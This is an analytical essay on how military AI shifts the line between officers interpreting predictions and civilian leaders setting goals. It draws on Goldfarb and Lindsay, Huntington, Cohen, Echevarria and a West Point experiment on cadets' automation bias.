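# Civilian and military roles in military AI: who interprets predictions and who sets goals

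## Civilian control, predictions and goals

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) largely to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a building is a headquarters, whether a truck carries missiles or whether a neighbouring army is about to attack. Much of the software consists of decision-support systems, which sort information, rank options or recommend an action to a person who then decides. Before acting on an estimate, someone has to judge how far to trust it, and someone has to decide what the operation is for and how much harm is tolerable. Democracies have generally left the first task to officers and intelligence analysts, and the second to elected leaders. This division is much older than AI and has never been clear-cut. It matters more as AI produces more estimates, because anyone who controls how an estimate is interpreted or what goal it serves can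 change who gets attacked.

### The parts of a decision

Economists who study AI break a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) applies this scheme to the armed forces. Data is information about the world, such as drone video or intercepted calls. Prediction, in the statistical sense used in the paper, means filling in missing information from the available data. It covers the present as well as the future, so labelling something in a satellite image as a "command post" is a prediction, just as forecasting next week's offensive is. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be, which economists call specifying the payoffs. In war, this means setting the objectives a force pursues and the limits it observes, including its rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use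 force. Action carries out the choice and produces new data. Military writers call this cycle the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), and Goldfarb and Lindsay caution that in a real organisation the phases run in parallel.

The scheme has no separate category for interpretation. A Georgia Tech summary of Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) equates prediction with the interpretation of data. That is fair for the machine's part, since turning pixels into a label is a kind of interpretation. But the person who receives the label must also consider how old the image is, whether the enemy has learned to park decoys there, and whether a score of 0.85 means the same in this city as it did in the desert where the engineers tested the model. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that personnel near the front will have to look at the predictions, assess whether the data behind them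 are reliable, and make value judgments about the mission.

Interpretation in this sense is the step between prediction and judgment, when someone decides what a prediction means in its setting and how far to trust it. It has a right answer, even if nobody learns it in time, because the building either is a headquarters or is not. Another photograph may show whether the headquarters is there, but deciding how many civilian lives its destruction is worth is a judgment, which has no right answer of that kind.

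### Huntington's line and Cohen's dialogue

Civilian control is the principle that political leaders, not military officers, have the final say over the use of armed force. The historian Richard Kohn (1997) writes that it lets a nation base its values and purposes on the popular will rather than on the choices of military leaders. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), Kohn and the political scientist Peter Feaver argue that civilians get to decide, whether or not they are wise, because voters choose and remove them. Civilians therefore have "a right to be wrong". A president may accept a risk that every general thinks foolish, and the generals must carry out the order, but holding office does not make the president's estimate of the risk more accurate. The democratic argument is therefore strongest for letting civilians set goals and choose which risks to accept, and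 it leaves open who should interpret the predictions.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington described a model he called objective control, in which civilians decide whether to fight and for what, officers plan and run the operations, and each side stays out of the other's sphere. The political scientist Risa Brooks explains in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) that officers get autonomy in their own field in exchange for staying "politically sterile and neutral" and deferring to whoever legitimately holds office. Civilians give officers guidance about goals, and officers give them military options in return. A journalist told Feaver and Kohn that civilians name the destination and "leave the driving to us". On this model, officers interpret military predictions and politicians set the goals.

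American officers still absorb the model early in their careers, and Brooks argues that it now serves them badly. One of her examples is the 2009 Afghanistan strategy review, in which General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, pressed for a controversial troop increase. Ten years later he described himself as a "technician" who had needed the troops to meet his operational objectives, and said the war was the civilian leadership's responsibility. Brooks finds this a strikingly narrow view of his job. The number of troops worth sending depended on President Obama's larger aim of preventing foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. Feaver and Kohn add that there is no fixed line between the civilian and military spheres. Civilians decide where to draw it, and they move it as the threat, the political stakes and the technology change.

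Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, rejected the separation of spheres in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. He called their relation with their generals an unequal dialogue. *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010) describes it as a conversation that must be candid, sometimes offensively so, but in which the political leader always has final authority. Cohen's leaders seldom disregarded military advice outright, but they asked questions about everything. Cohen argues that they had to, because war is political down to its details and generals disagree with one another. An officer promoted in peacetime may also be the wrong adviser for the current war, and only close questioning will reveal this.

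Cohen told PBS NewsHour about an episode that shows how such questioning crosses Huntington's line. In January 1941, Britain expected a German invasion in the spring, and the invaders had just done very well in a British exercise. Churchill asked how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed, and where the Germans were supposed to have found their fuel. The exercise was a prediction, made without AI, and Churchill was checking its assumptions before acting on it. Huntington would have left that to the officers. But the war cabinet was about to decide whether to send many tanks to North Africa or keep them at home in case of an invasion, and it could hardly choose how much risk to accept without knowing how far to trust the estimate of that risk.

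Cohen told PBS NewsHour another story from the same war, about a question of judgment. The Royal Air Force's bomber commanders wanted to drop chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radar, during raids on Germany. The commanders of British air defence objected that the Germans would learn the trick and use it over British cities. Both groups thought chaff would work. They had to weigh the safety of bomber crews against the safety of people at home, and the question went up to the prime minister.

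Blankshain (2020) points out in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* that Cohen selected cases in which civilian intervention led to good outcomes. His evidence therefore shows that meddling can help, but not that it usually does. Civilians can also press so hard that dialogue stops. Blankshain cites Brooks's work on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, closely supervised a resistant military. He got compliance, but the same methods narrowed the range of views that reached decision-makers, and planning for the aftermath suffered.

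### Who sets the aims, the rules and the targets

Law and military procedure assign most of the goal-setting to particular offices. The US Congress can authorise the use of force and controls the size and equipment of the services. Blankshain reports that the president and the defense secretary control strategy and the rules of engagement. Below them, the commander of an operation sets the priorities among targets and the criteria for identifying them, and can delegate approval of the target list, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on choosing targets. The identification criteria are close to what decision theorists call a threshold, the probability at which the decision changes from "do not strike" to "strike".

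The Joint Chiefs of Staff define "sensitive targets" as those that warrant review and approval by the president or the defense secretary. The grounds include a high probability of civilian harm, diplomatic trouble with nearby states, environmental damage and hostile public opinion. Cohen would want a politician involved in much the same sort of cases. But senior military commanders normally write the criteria, in their plans and orders, and whether a strike meets them can depend on an estimate of collateral damage, which is a prediction. An officer who reads too little harm into that estimate keeps the decision from civilian leaders, intentionally or not.

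British ministers have firmer control over rules of engagement. *Military planning for the invasion, January to March 2003*, a chapter of the official Iraq war inquiry, describes these rules as the way ministers give commanders political direction on the use of force, within legal constraints. A compendium sorts them into 21 types of action, each with a range of options that begins at outright prohibition. Forces News' *Turning the tide* reports that John Healey, as defence secretary, announced in late 2025 that the Royal Navy's rules would change so that it could monitor Russian warships slightly differently. The government declined to tell Parliament what he had amended, citing national security in the Ministry of Defence's *Navy* (2025), so voters cannot find out what limits ministers have set.

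Alliances add another layer of authority. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, authorises actions, the strategic commander directs them, and the joint force commander carries them out.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation separates goals from interpretation more sharply than these procedures do. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a force must decide which of 1,000 buildings to strike. A strike on a real military target is worth B. A strike on a civilian building, made in the belief that it is a target, costs L. Leaving a building alone is worth 0. If a building has probability p of being a real target, the expected value of striking it is

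pB − (1 − p)L

and this is greater than zero when

p > L / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad a mistake is (L) compared with how good a success is (B), so whoever sets that ratio has made the judgment in advance for every building on the list.

Suppose a model gives 400 of the buildings a probability of 0.95, another 300 a probability of 0.85, and the last 300 a probability of 0.60. If the leaders hold that a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good (L = 9B), the threshold is 0.90. Only the 400 buildings at 0.95 pass, so the force strikes those and should expect 5 per cent of the strikes, or 20, to hit civilian buildings.

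Now suppose the leaders decide that a mistake is only four times as bad (L = 4B). The threshold drops to 4/5, or 0.80, so the 300 buildings at 0.85 qualify. Striking them adds 45 expected errors, for a total of 700 strikes and 65 expected errors. The model and the conditions on the ground are the same, so the increase comes entirely from the change in the leaders' goals. Civilian control reserves such changes for people who answer to voters, or for officers to whom those people have knowingly delegated the decision.

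If L stays at 4B but the buildings scored at 0.85 are really military targets only 70 per cent of the time, 90 of those 300 strikes hit civilian buildings instead of 45, and total errors rise to 110. Since 0.70 is below the threshold of 0.80, the force should not have struck any buildings in the group. By the leaders' own values, striking the group would have been worth 75B had the scores been right, but at 70 per cent it is worth minus 150B. This is a failure of interpretation, because the goals stayed the same and someone took the 0.85 score at face value.

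| Case (invented numbers) | Threshold | Strikes | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9B, scores correct | 0.90 | 400 | 20 |
| L = 4B, scores correct | 0.80 | 700 | 65 |
| L = 4B, the 0.85 group right only 70% of the time | 0.80 | 700 | 110 |

The last row shows a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predictions are true. A model is well calibrated at 0.85 if about 85 of every 100 buildings with that score are real targets. Checking this in war is hard because someone has to establish afterwards what each building was, including those that nobody struck. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a capable enemy to move "beyond the training set", which means behaving in ways not found in the data used to build the model. Scores that were reliable in the spring may therefore mislead by the autumn, and a person who knows the enemy has to notice the change.

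Good calibration does not protect against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead a person to reject it. Of the 400 buildings at 0.95, about 20 are civilian even if the model is perfectly calibrated. An analyst might have a recent photograph of children in the yard of one of them and still approve the strike because the score is high. The score would be a fair summary of the model's data, but the analyst would have ignored better evidence.

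The law of war limits attacks whatever values a leader chooses for B and L. If a leader who cared nothing for civilians set L at zero, the threshold would be zero and all 1,000 buildings would qualify. Striking them all would still be unlawful, because attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones and take feasible steps to verify what they are attacking. Even if a building is certainly a headquarters, the law forbids attacking it when the expected harm to civilians in and around it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The formula omits this harm because it counts only the harm from mistaken identity. Some armies, including Israel's in Gaza, have set numbers of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike, but staying within such a number does not make a strike lawful.

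### Politicisation from above and from below

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to involve civilians in tactical questions and officers in political ones, which they call "a recipe for politicization from above and below". Politicisation from above happens when political leaders distort predictions, or pressure the people who interpret them, to suit a policy or partisan aim. Politicisation from below happens when military personnel use predictions, or their control of the systems that make them, to advance political or institutional aims.

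Both are easy to produce in the invented example. Leaders who have announced a threshold of 0.90 may want more strikes without admitting that they now care less about mistakes. They can press the analysts to raise the 0.85 group's score to 0.92. Strikes then rise from 400 to 700, as they would if L had fallen to 4B, while the official threshold stays at 0.90. Officers who want a bigger campaign can inflate the scores in the same way without any prompting. Officers who think the campaign is a mistake can lower the 0.95 group's score to 0.88, which would prevent all strikes.

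In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, Brooks uses Carrie Lee's term "indirect politicisation" for officers who, without being ordered to, guess what political leaders would like to hear and shape their advice to fit, against their own assessment. She warns just as firmly against officers who distort their advice to get the outcome they prefer. Kohn, in a passage that Blankshain quotes, lists ways they can do this, which include framing the alternatives, "predicting nasty consequences", leaking to the press, going to friends in Congress, and carrying out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Feaver and Kohn observe that the phrase "best military advice" can also put pressure on leaders, because "best" implies that only one option is sound. But in 2006, distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush both for and against sending more troops to Iraq.

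Honest questioning can look much the same from outside. Churchill also pressed his planners about an inconvenient estimate, but he asked about ships, losses and fuel, and the answers could have shown the danger to be greater or smaller than the exercise suggested. A leader who asks analysts only for a higher score rules out answers that would lower it. Civilians also have trouble detecting the practice when it starts with subordinates, because the military, as Feaver argues in work that Blankshain summarises, knows more about its own activities than its civilian supervisors do. An investigator who finds 700 strikes where the announced policy implied 400 would need the ratio of L to B that the leaders approved, the model's original scores, and a record of who altered them and why.

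## Why scholars expect AI to blur the two roles

Ministers and generals argued about estimates long before computers, so AI can make politicisation more likely only if it changes something about those arguments. Goldfarb and Lindsay focus on how AI reduces the resources needed to make a prediction. Brooks, in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (2018), examines how much civilians can find out about military work. The strategy scholar Antulio Echevarria, in *The New Unequal Dialogue* (2020), asks what consequences a politician will face for overruling a good forecast. All of them wrote before language models were common in military headquarters. They had few cases to draw on, and Echevarria calls his own article "necessarily speculative".

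### Cheaper predictions and the demand for judgment

In their 2022 article, Goldfarb and Lindsay describe judgment as a complement to AI. They think more predictions require more judgment, because someone still has to decide what the possible outcomes are worth. If a staff that could examine ten buildings a day gets software that scores 1,000, it has 1,000 decisions to make instead of ten. Goldfarb and Lindsay also treat good data as a complement, and warn that both good data and clear judgment may be lacking in war.

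Who makes these decisions depends on whether anyone can write them down in advance. In the invented example above, a single threshold of 0.80 covers all 1,000 buildings, which gives an organisation's leaders a reason to keep that judgment for themselves. Brooks describes how the commander of a carrier strike group might tell a system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the subordinate commanders who coordinate the ship's defence today.

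Many judgments are hard to handle this way. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw a comparison with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment but diabetes or depression requires a separate decision for each patient. To extend the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 300 buildings scored at 0.85 are in a district whose leaders are negotiating to change sides. A mistaken strike there would end the talks, so it is nine times as bad as a successful strike is good, and the right threshold for the district is 0.90. Under the general threshold of 0.80, the force strikes all 100 buildings and expects a gain of 25B. When the effect on the talks is included, the expected value of the same strikes is minus 50B.

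An officer who knows about the talks has to decide how much worse a mistake would be in that district, which is a question about the aims of the war and so part of the civilian role. Ministers who want to decide it themselves have to take on part of the military role by learning how the software groups and scores buildings, and then tell the staff to treat the district separately.

In 1999, General Charles Krulak wrote about the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose actions can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that with AI, the corporal must also be something of a hacker, able to reprogram systems when the unexpected happens. They foresee a "political corporal" at the bottom of the chain of command and a politician acting as a tactical leader at the top. Because more people can block a decision, some decisions will stall, and others will go through only after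 each group gets something for itself. Responsibility will also be so widely shared that nobody can say who made the choice.

Scholars expect AI to blur the two roles only in some cases, because they think its usefulness depends on how much data is available for a task and how hard the task's judgments are.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment defined in advance | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
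| Judgment difficult | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

A system that orders spare parts should cause few disputes between ministers and generals, because the goal is clear and the data are good. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, the danger is misinterpretation. For example, a machine might fire on civilians it has misidentified as soldiers. The roles should blur most in intelligence and planning, where AI produces much useful output but people disagree about what it is for. A task can also move between these categories during a war, as the enemy changes its behaviour or the government changes its aims, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think people have to notice such shifts.

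Even if AI makes judgment more valuable, as the economic argument holds, people may not exercise more of it, because a force cannot train experienced officers as fast as it can buy software. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep the users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior official who had worked on AI in combat told its reporter that after about two weeks of any conflict a force is running through its target list, and the question becomes "how fast can you generate targets?" An officer under that pressure may approve the machine's output without weighing it. James Johnson, a scholar of international relations, goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), doubting that AI can reliably complement human commanders, let alone replace them.

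Commanders may also have more choice about how far to centralise control than the economics implies. The Defence Horizon Journal's *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recommends that they deliberately vary between centralised and decentralised control as the situation requires. But a commander who can take over subordinates' decisions at will can also take over the awkward ones, so anyone with a political motive could exploit this choice.

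### What civilians can find out

Brooks expects AI to widen the gap between what officers know and what their civilian supervisors can find out. Political appointees at the Pentagon would need technical training to do their jobs. They would struggle to test a general's argument that rested on a model's output, especially if the general could not explain the output either. Civilians would have more reason to suspect officers of using the technology as a pretext for the policy they preferred. Officers would also have more room to do something other than what their superiors want, which political scientists call shirking.

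Brooks also expects disputes over how much to delegate to machines. Commanders may accept the risks of autonomous weapons for the military benefits, while civilians worry about the political consequences when a machine kills someone. Officers also have an interest in protecting their profession. In the 1950s General Matthew Ridgway campaigned against President Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation, which relied on the threat of nuclear weapons, because he feared it would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war. Brooks can imagine future generals mobilising in the same way against technology companies and their machines.

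Opaque advice can also reduce the influence of the officer who presents it. In 2016 Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that its opponent, Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Brooks suggests that civilians who receive an equally baffling military recommendation may discount it or consult an AI system of their own. A defence secretary has to decide whether to follow such advice before seeing the results, whereas Lee could judge the move after the game.

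The widest gap, though, probably won't be between officers and civilians. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, sort the people around a military AI system into developers who build it, users who rely on it, and integrators who fit it into the organisation and translate between the other two. Their users include both political leaders and high-ranking officers. A minister and a general may therefore know equally little about how a model works, while an engineer understands its limits. In the international relations scholar Toni Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Sarah Logan similarly warns, in discussing language models, that intelligence agencies cannot easily check the credibility of data they buy from commercial vendors.

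Software also leaves records, unlike a general's hunch. In the same report, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis observe that an organisation can document a model's output and refer to it later, even when nobody can explain how the model arrived at it. A legislator with access to the logs could learn what the system recommended, when, and who approved it, but might still not learn why the system recommended it. Whether AI widens the gap overall will depend a good deal on who can see those logs.

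### Advice that is hard to overrule

Echevarria argues that civilians can overrule generals because military advice is opinion, though often seasoned opinion. AI could bring that advice closer to fact by searching war games, simulations and historical campaigns for patterns. The public would come to trust the results if they were consistently better than human judgment, even if they were imperfect. He draws a comparison with the West Point football team, which consults its analytics on fourth down, a team's last chance to gain enough ground to keep the ball. The team succeeded on 85.7 per cent of its attempts in 2018 and 66.7 per cent in 2019. The comparison is generous, because football teams play the same kind of down repeatedly, while there are few past cases comparable to the invasion of Iraq.

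Echevarria's main examples are arguments that did not involve AI. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the figure as "wildly off the mark". Echevarria concedes that some research disputes Shinseki's number, but thinks they could not have dismissed it so easily if analytics had supported it. He also asks how much harder it would have been for Obama to resist McChrystal's pressure for more troops in 2009 if the general's assessment had carried the name of a respected analytics organisation with a large database of past counterinsurgencies.

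His reasoning is about incentives, and a little arithmetic with invented numbers makes it clearer. Suppose a president gains G from rejecting military advice and following a preferred policy, but loses K in public standing if events prove the advice right. If the president thinks this will happen with probability r, rejecting the advice pays only when

G > rK.

Suppose K is 1.5G. If the advice is a general's opinion and r is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.75G, which is less than G, so the president overrules the general. If analytics raise r to 0.8, the expected loss is 1.2G, which is more than G, so the president gives way, even though the president's legal powers are the same. Echevarria calls this outcome "de facto" military supremacy. He adds that the American public holds officers in much higher esteem than politicians, which corresponds to a large K in the formula.

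He also points out that civilians can respond by buying their own analytics. A rival forecast might persuade the president that r is lower than the generals say. Even if it proved wrong, it would give the president an excuse, and so reduce K. Theodore Roosevelt did something similar without computers in 1907, when he orchestrated a debate over battleships armed only with big guns and displaced Alfred Thayer Mahan as the country's leading naval expert.

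But rival analytics also involve a third party, the firms that sell them. Echevarria expects the firm with the best record to become the "Harvard of strategic analytics" and charge accordingly, and he warns that its advice may weaken the politicians who pay for it. AI companies already have a part in American defence work. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made in late 2024 to provide models for it.

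Officers may not gain as much as the argument suggests, either. The American military services seldom agree, and Echevarria expects them to fight over whose findings to accept. He thinks one commander could be censured for ignoring the official analytics, and another could be removed from command for following them when they were wrong.

The larger difficulty is that both of Echevarria's examples mix a prediction with a judgment. A database might show that small occupation forces tend to fail, but not whether a stable Iraq was worth several hundred thousand soldiers. Likewise, McChrystal's estimates could not settle what Obama wanted from Afghanistan. Better forecasts therefore leave a president as free in principle to choose the goal as before, though voters may see only that the president rejected the forecast. Echevarria says much less about leaders who intervene earlier by choosing the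 analysts or the assumptions, as Rumsfeld would have had good reason to do with such a database.

### Whether war supplies what AI needs

All of this assumes that AI can forecast war well enough to be trusted. Lindsay doubts this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that commercial AI works because it operates within stable institutions, with common data standards, enforceable rules, and broad agreement about what a company is trying to do. Wars break out where such institutions are weak, so the conditions that favour war are the worst ones for AI.

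Lindsay tests the point against eight conditions under which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say machine learning does well. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples, and clear feedback on clear goals. It should not require long reasoning from background knowledge, detailed explanations, perfect answers or physical skill, and it should not change quickly. Lindsay thinks war comes closest to meeting the condition that answers need not be perfect, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, though they accept much less error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. The condition about explanations matters for civilian control because superiors press their subordinates to justify their advice, and an adviser who can only report what the model recommended cannot do so. Lindsay also finds it ironic that people expect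 AI to speed war up, because faster change would make AI's predictions worse.

Lindsay's historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated missile shield. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Engineers could not test it under realistic conditions before its first use, and the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. In Vietnam, programmers had fixed such problems in the field, but a missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. Lindsay argues that better AI does not remove the problem, because the enemy and politics cause it as much as the code does.

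Lindsay's reasoning has held up better than his forecasts. In 2023 he joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away. In the 2026 war on Iran the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Lindsay, writing for Georgia Tech in March 2026, attributed this to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. That fits his theory reasonably well, because American targeting is a long-established routine with its own staff, forms and databases. It also suggests that AI will strengthen officers' arguments with civilian leaders most when the subject is which targets to strike, because officers will have better evidence for a list of targets than for a claim that bombing will make a government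 surrender.

### Systems that draft plans

When Goldfarb and Lindsay described AI as prediction in 2020, the best-known military example was Project Maven, an American programme that used software to sort through drone video. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has since spent several years experimenting with generative AI in planning events and command exercises. A plan contains choices, so "prediction" may no longer be the right word for it.

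Lindsay classes generative AI as statistical prediction, which is accurate as an account of the mechanism. Erskine and Miller explain that a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, and they conclude that such models only appear to deliberate. But the mechanism is a poor guide to the output's effect in a headquarters. A draft plan that puts a bridge ahead of a power station ranks two outcomes, however that ranking was produced, and a tired staff that adopts the plan also adopts the ranking.

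More recent writers describe this change in function. Elise Annett and James Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), call AI systems "epistemic actors" because they identify valuable data and present commanders with "actionable options". "Actors" is too strong a word, but commanders do choose from the options the systems present. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says AI pushes "elements of judgment deeper into the system". Ideally, it adds, this would leave people more time for larger choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

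In the invented example, civilian leaders can apply their own threshold if the staff give them a list of scores. With only a list of recommended strikes, they cannot tell why a building is missing. The model may have scored the building at 0.60, or it may have scored it at 0.85 and then applied a threshold of 0.90. In the second case, someone has already decided how bad a mistake would be, perhaps without anyone noticing that it was a decision. That person might be a general, an engineer or whoever typed the instructions.

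Plans are also harder to check than labels. The U.S. Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out that when software identifies an enemy vehicle, operators can in principle verify the result and retrain the model if it was wrong. A force carries out only one plan and cannot go back to see how the others would have turned out. Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument still holds. Christopher Denzel argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that the scarcest thing in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no", which is roughly what one would expect once drafting takes almost no effort. Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction is still useful for analyzing a decision, but it no longer shows which parts people do and which parts the software does.

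### Advice on going to war

The most consequential advice concerns whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller see two ways for AI to enter that decision. A state could automate some of its defences, such as its response to a cyberattack, and a machine could then in effect start a war. Or leaders could consult decision-support systems but make the choice themselves. Companies and American special forces have reportedly tested software that forecasts enemy attacks, including attacks by the Taliban. Erskine and Miller think AI will soon be used more directly in decisions on war, though they accept that this is still speculation.

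Echevarria's argument requires a track record that nobody can build at this level. Müller and colleagues compare cryptography, where people discover a failure when the enemy reads a message and acts on it. If a state strikes first because a model classified its neighbour's troop movements as preparation for an attack, no one will learn whether the neighbour would have attacked. A government could still trust the model, perhaps because the same company's software had been good at finding tanks. In a crisis, it would be easy to mistake that success for evidence that the model can predict attacks.

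Erskine warns of a subtler risk, which she calls "predicted permissibility". Whether a war would be lawful and justified is a complex judgment on which reasonable advisers differ. A system that gives a single confident answer makes that judgment look like a prediction, and may make war seem more permissible than it is. She also warns of "misplaced responsibility", when leaders come to feel that the machine has made the decision for them. On her account, civilian leaders can give up their part of the decision in these ways even if nobody in the military is trying to take it.

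The remedies in her report differ. Davis wants experts such as high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists at the core of the decision, because technicians cannot interpret the output in context. This makes good sense for interpretation, but if the experts also decided whether to fight, they would take over a choice that democracies reserve for elected leaders. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of specialists in law, ethics and technology, with ties to both the armed forces and the political system. It might catch errors that generals and ministers both miss, but it would add another party to the dialogue, and someone would have to appoint its members. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful, and think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an adversary is acting out of fear. That might help a president ask the generals better questions.

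Governments have so far agreed on limits mainly for nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller list pledges by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024. These promises require a human to give the order, but they still allow AI to shape the warning that a president reads beforehand, and they don't specify who tells the president how far to believe it.

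### What the cases could show

If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, records from AI-equipped forces should show ministers arguing about confidence scores and junior officers deciding questions about the war's aims. Both should be more common in intelligence and planning than in logistics. If officers approve a machine's targets within seconds, that would be evidence against the idea that judgment spreads through the ranks, even if judgment has become more valuable.

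Brooks's view would gain support if civilians asked why a system recommended something and got no usable answer, or found out months later that someone had changed its settings. If inspectors or legislators could reconstruct a decision from the logs, that would be evidence that the gap can also narrow. Lindsay would expect systems to do well in routine work and to fail when the enemy adapts or when leaders disagree about what they want.

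Echevarria needs the rarest kind of evidence, a case in which a leader disagrees with military advice and has the power to reject it, but gives way because of the analytics behind it. If leaders reject unwelcome forecasts with few consequences, or remove the people who produced them, that would suggest that politicisation from above is the more pressing danger. A leader may also give way because the forecast was convincing, as good advice should be. To rule that out, an investigator would need minutes, a memoir or other evidence that the leader still disagreed after the briefing.

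## Experiments on how officers and civilians use AI advice

Huntington's model leaves military predictions to officers because it assumes officers interpret them better than civilians do. Researchers have only recently begun to test this assumption with machine predictions. They look for two opposite errors, accepting machine advice that is wrong (automation bias) and rejecting machine advice that is right (algorithm aversion). Most of their participants have been cadets or serving officers, and none of the experiments below tested ministers or legislators.

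### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025 and came from a compulsory international relations course, whose director emailed 529 students and offered a small amount of course credit. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

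Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. In the five harder timed rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features.

After participants answered, they usually saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. This gave eight conditions, and a ninth had no recommendation.

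Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias and failing to follow its right answer as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
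| Chance of following AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The adjusted estimates account for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

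The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Neither group responded significantly differently to advice from an AI than to advice from a human analyst. Asking how well a source has been tested is a good habit for anyone who interprets predictions, but it brought no benefit here because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice independently of how they described its source.

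Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. The researchers expected cadets to reject good advice less often than the public would, but found no difference.

The 44 per cent figure is hard to take at face value, however. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the expected number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The advice was right in roughly half of those rounds, about 258, and cadets left their answer unchanged in 229. Many of them had presumably already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that a participant who didn't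 switch may simply have been confident in the first answer. The result on automation bias is more reliable, though it covers only people who followed bad advice, not those who failed to act because no alert came.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, is the reason, but say they cannot prove it. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between the two possible answers would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice either, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The groups also differed in nationality and sex,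 and the cadets took the test three years later, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on knowing about new technology.

The experiment supports a fairly modest claim, that future officers are harder to mislead than other young people when they can check the machine's answer for themselves. It tested cadets and young people with some university education, so the results may not apply to generals or ministers. Generals usually receive an estimate after several layers of staff have worked on it, and ministers have advisers and more time than the experiment's ten seconds. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on sergeants and on officers in mid-career and later.

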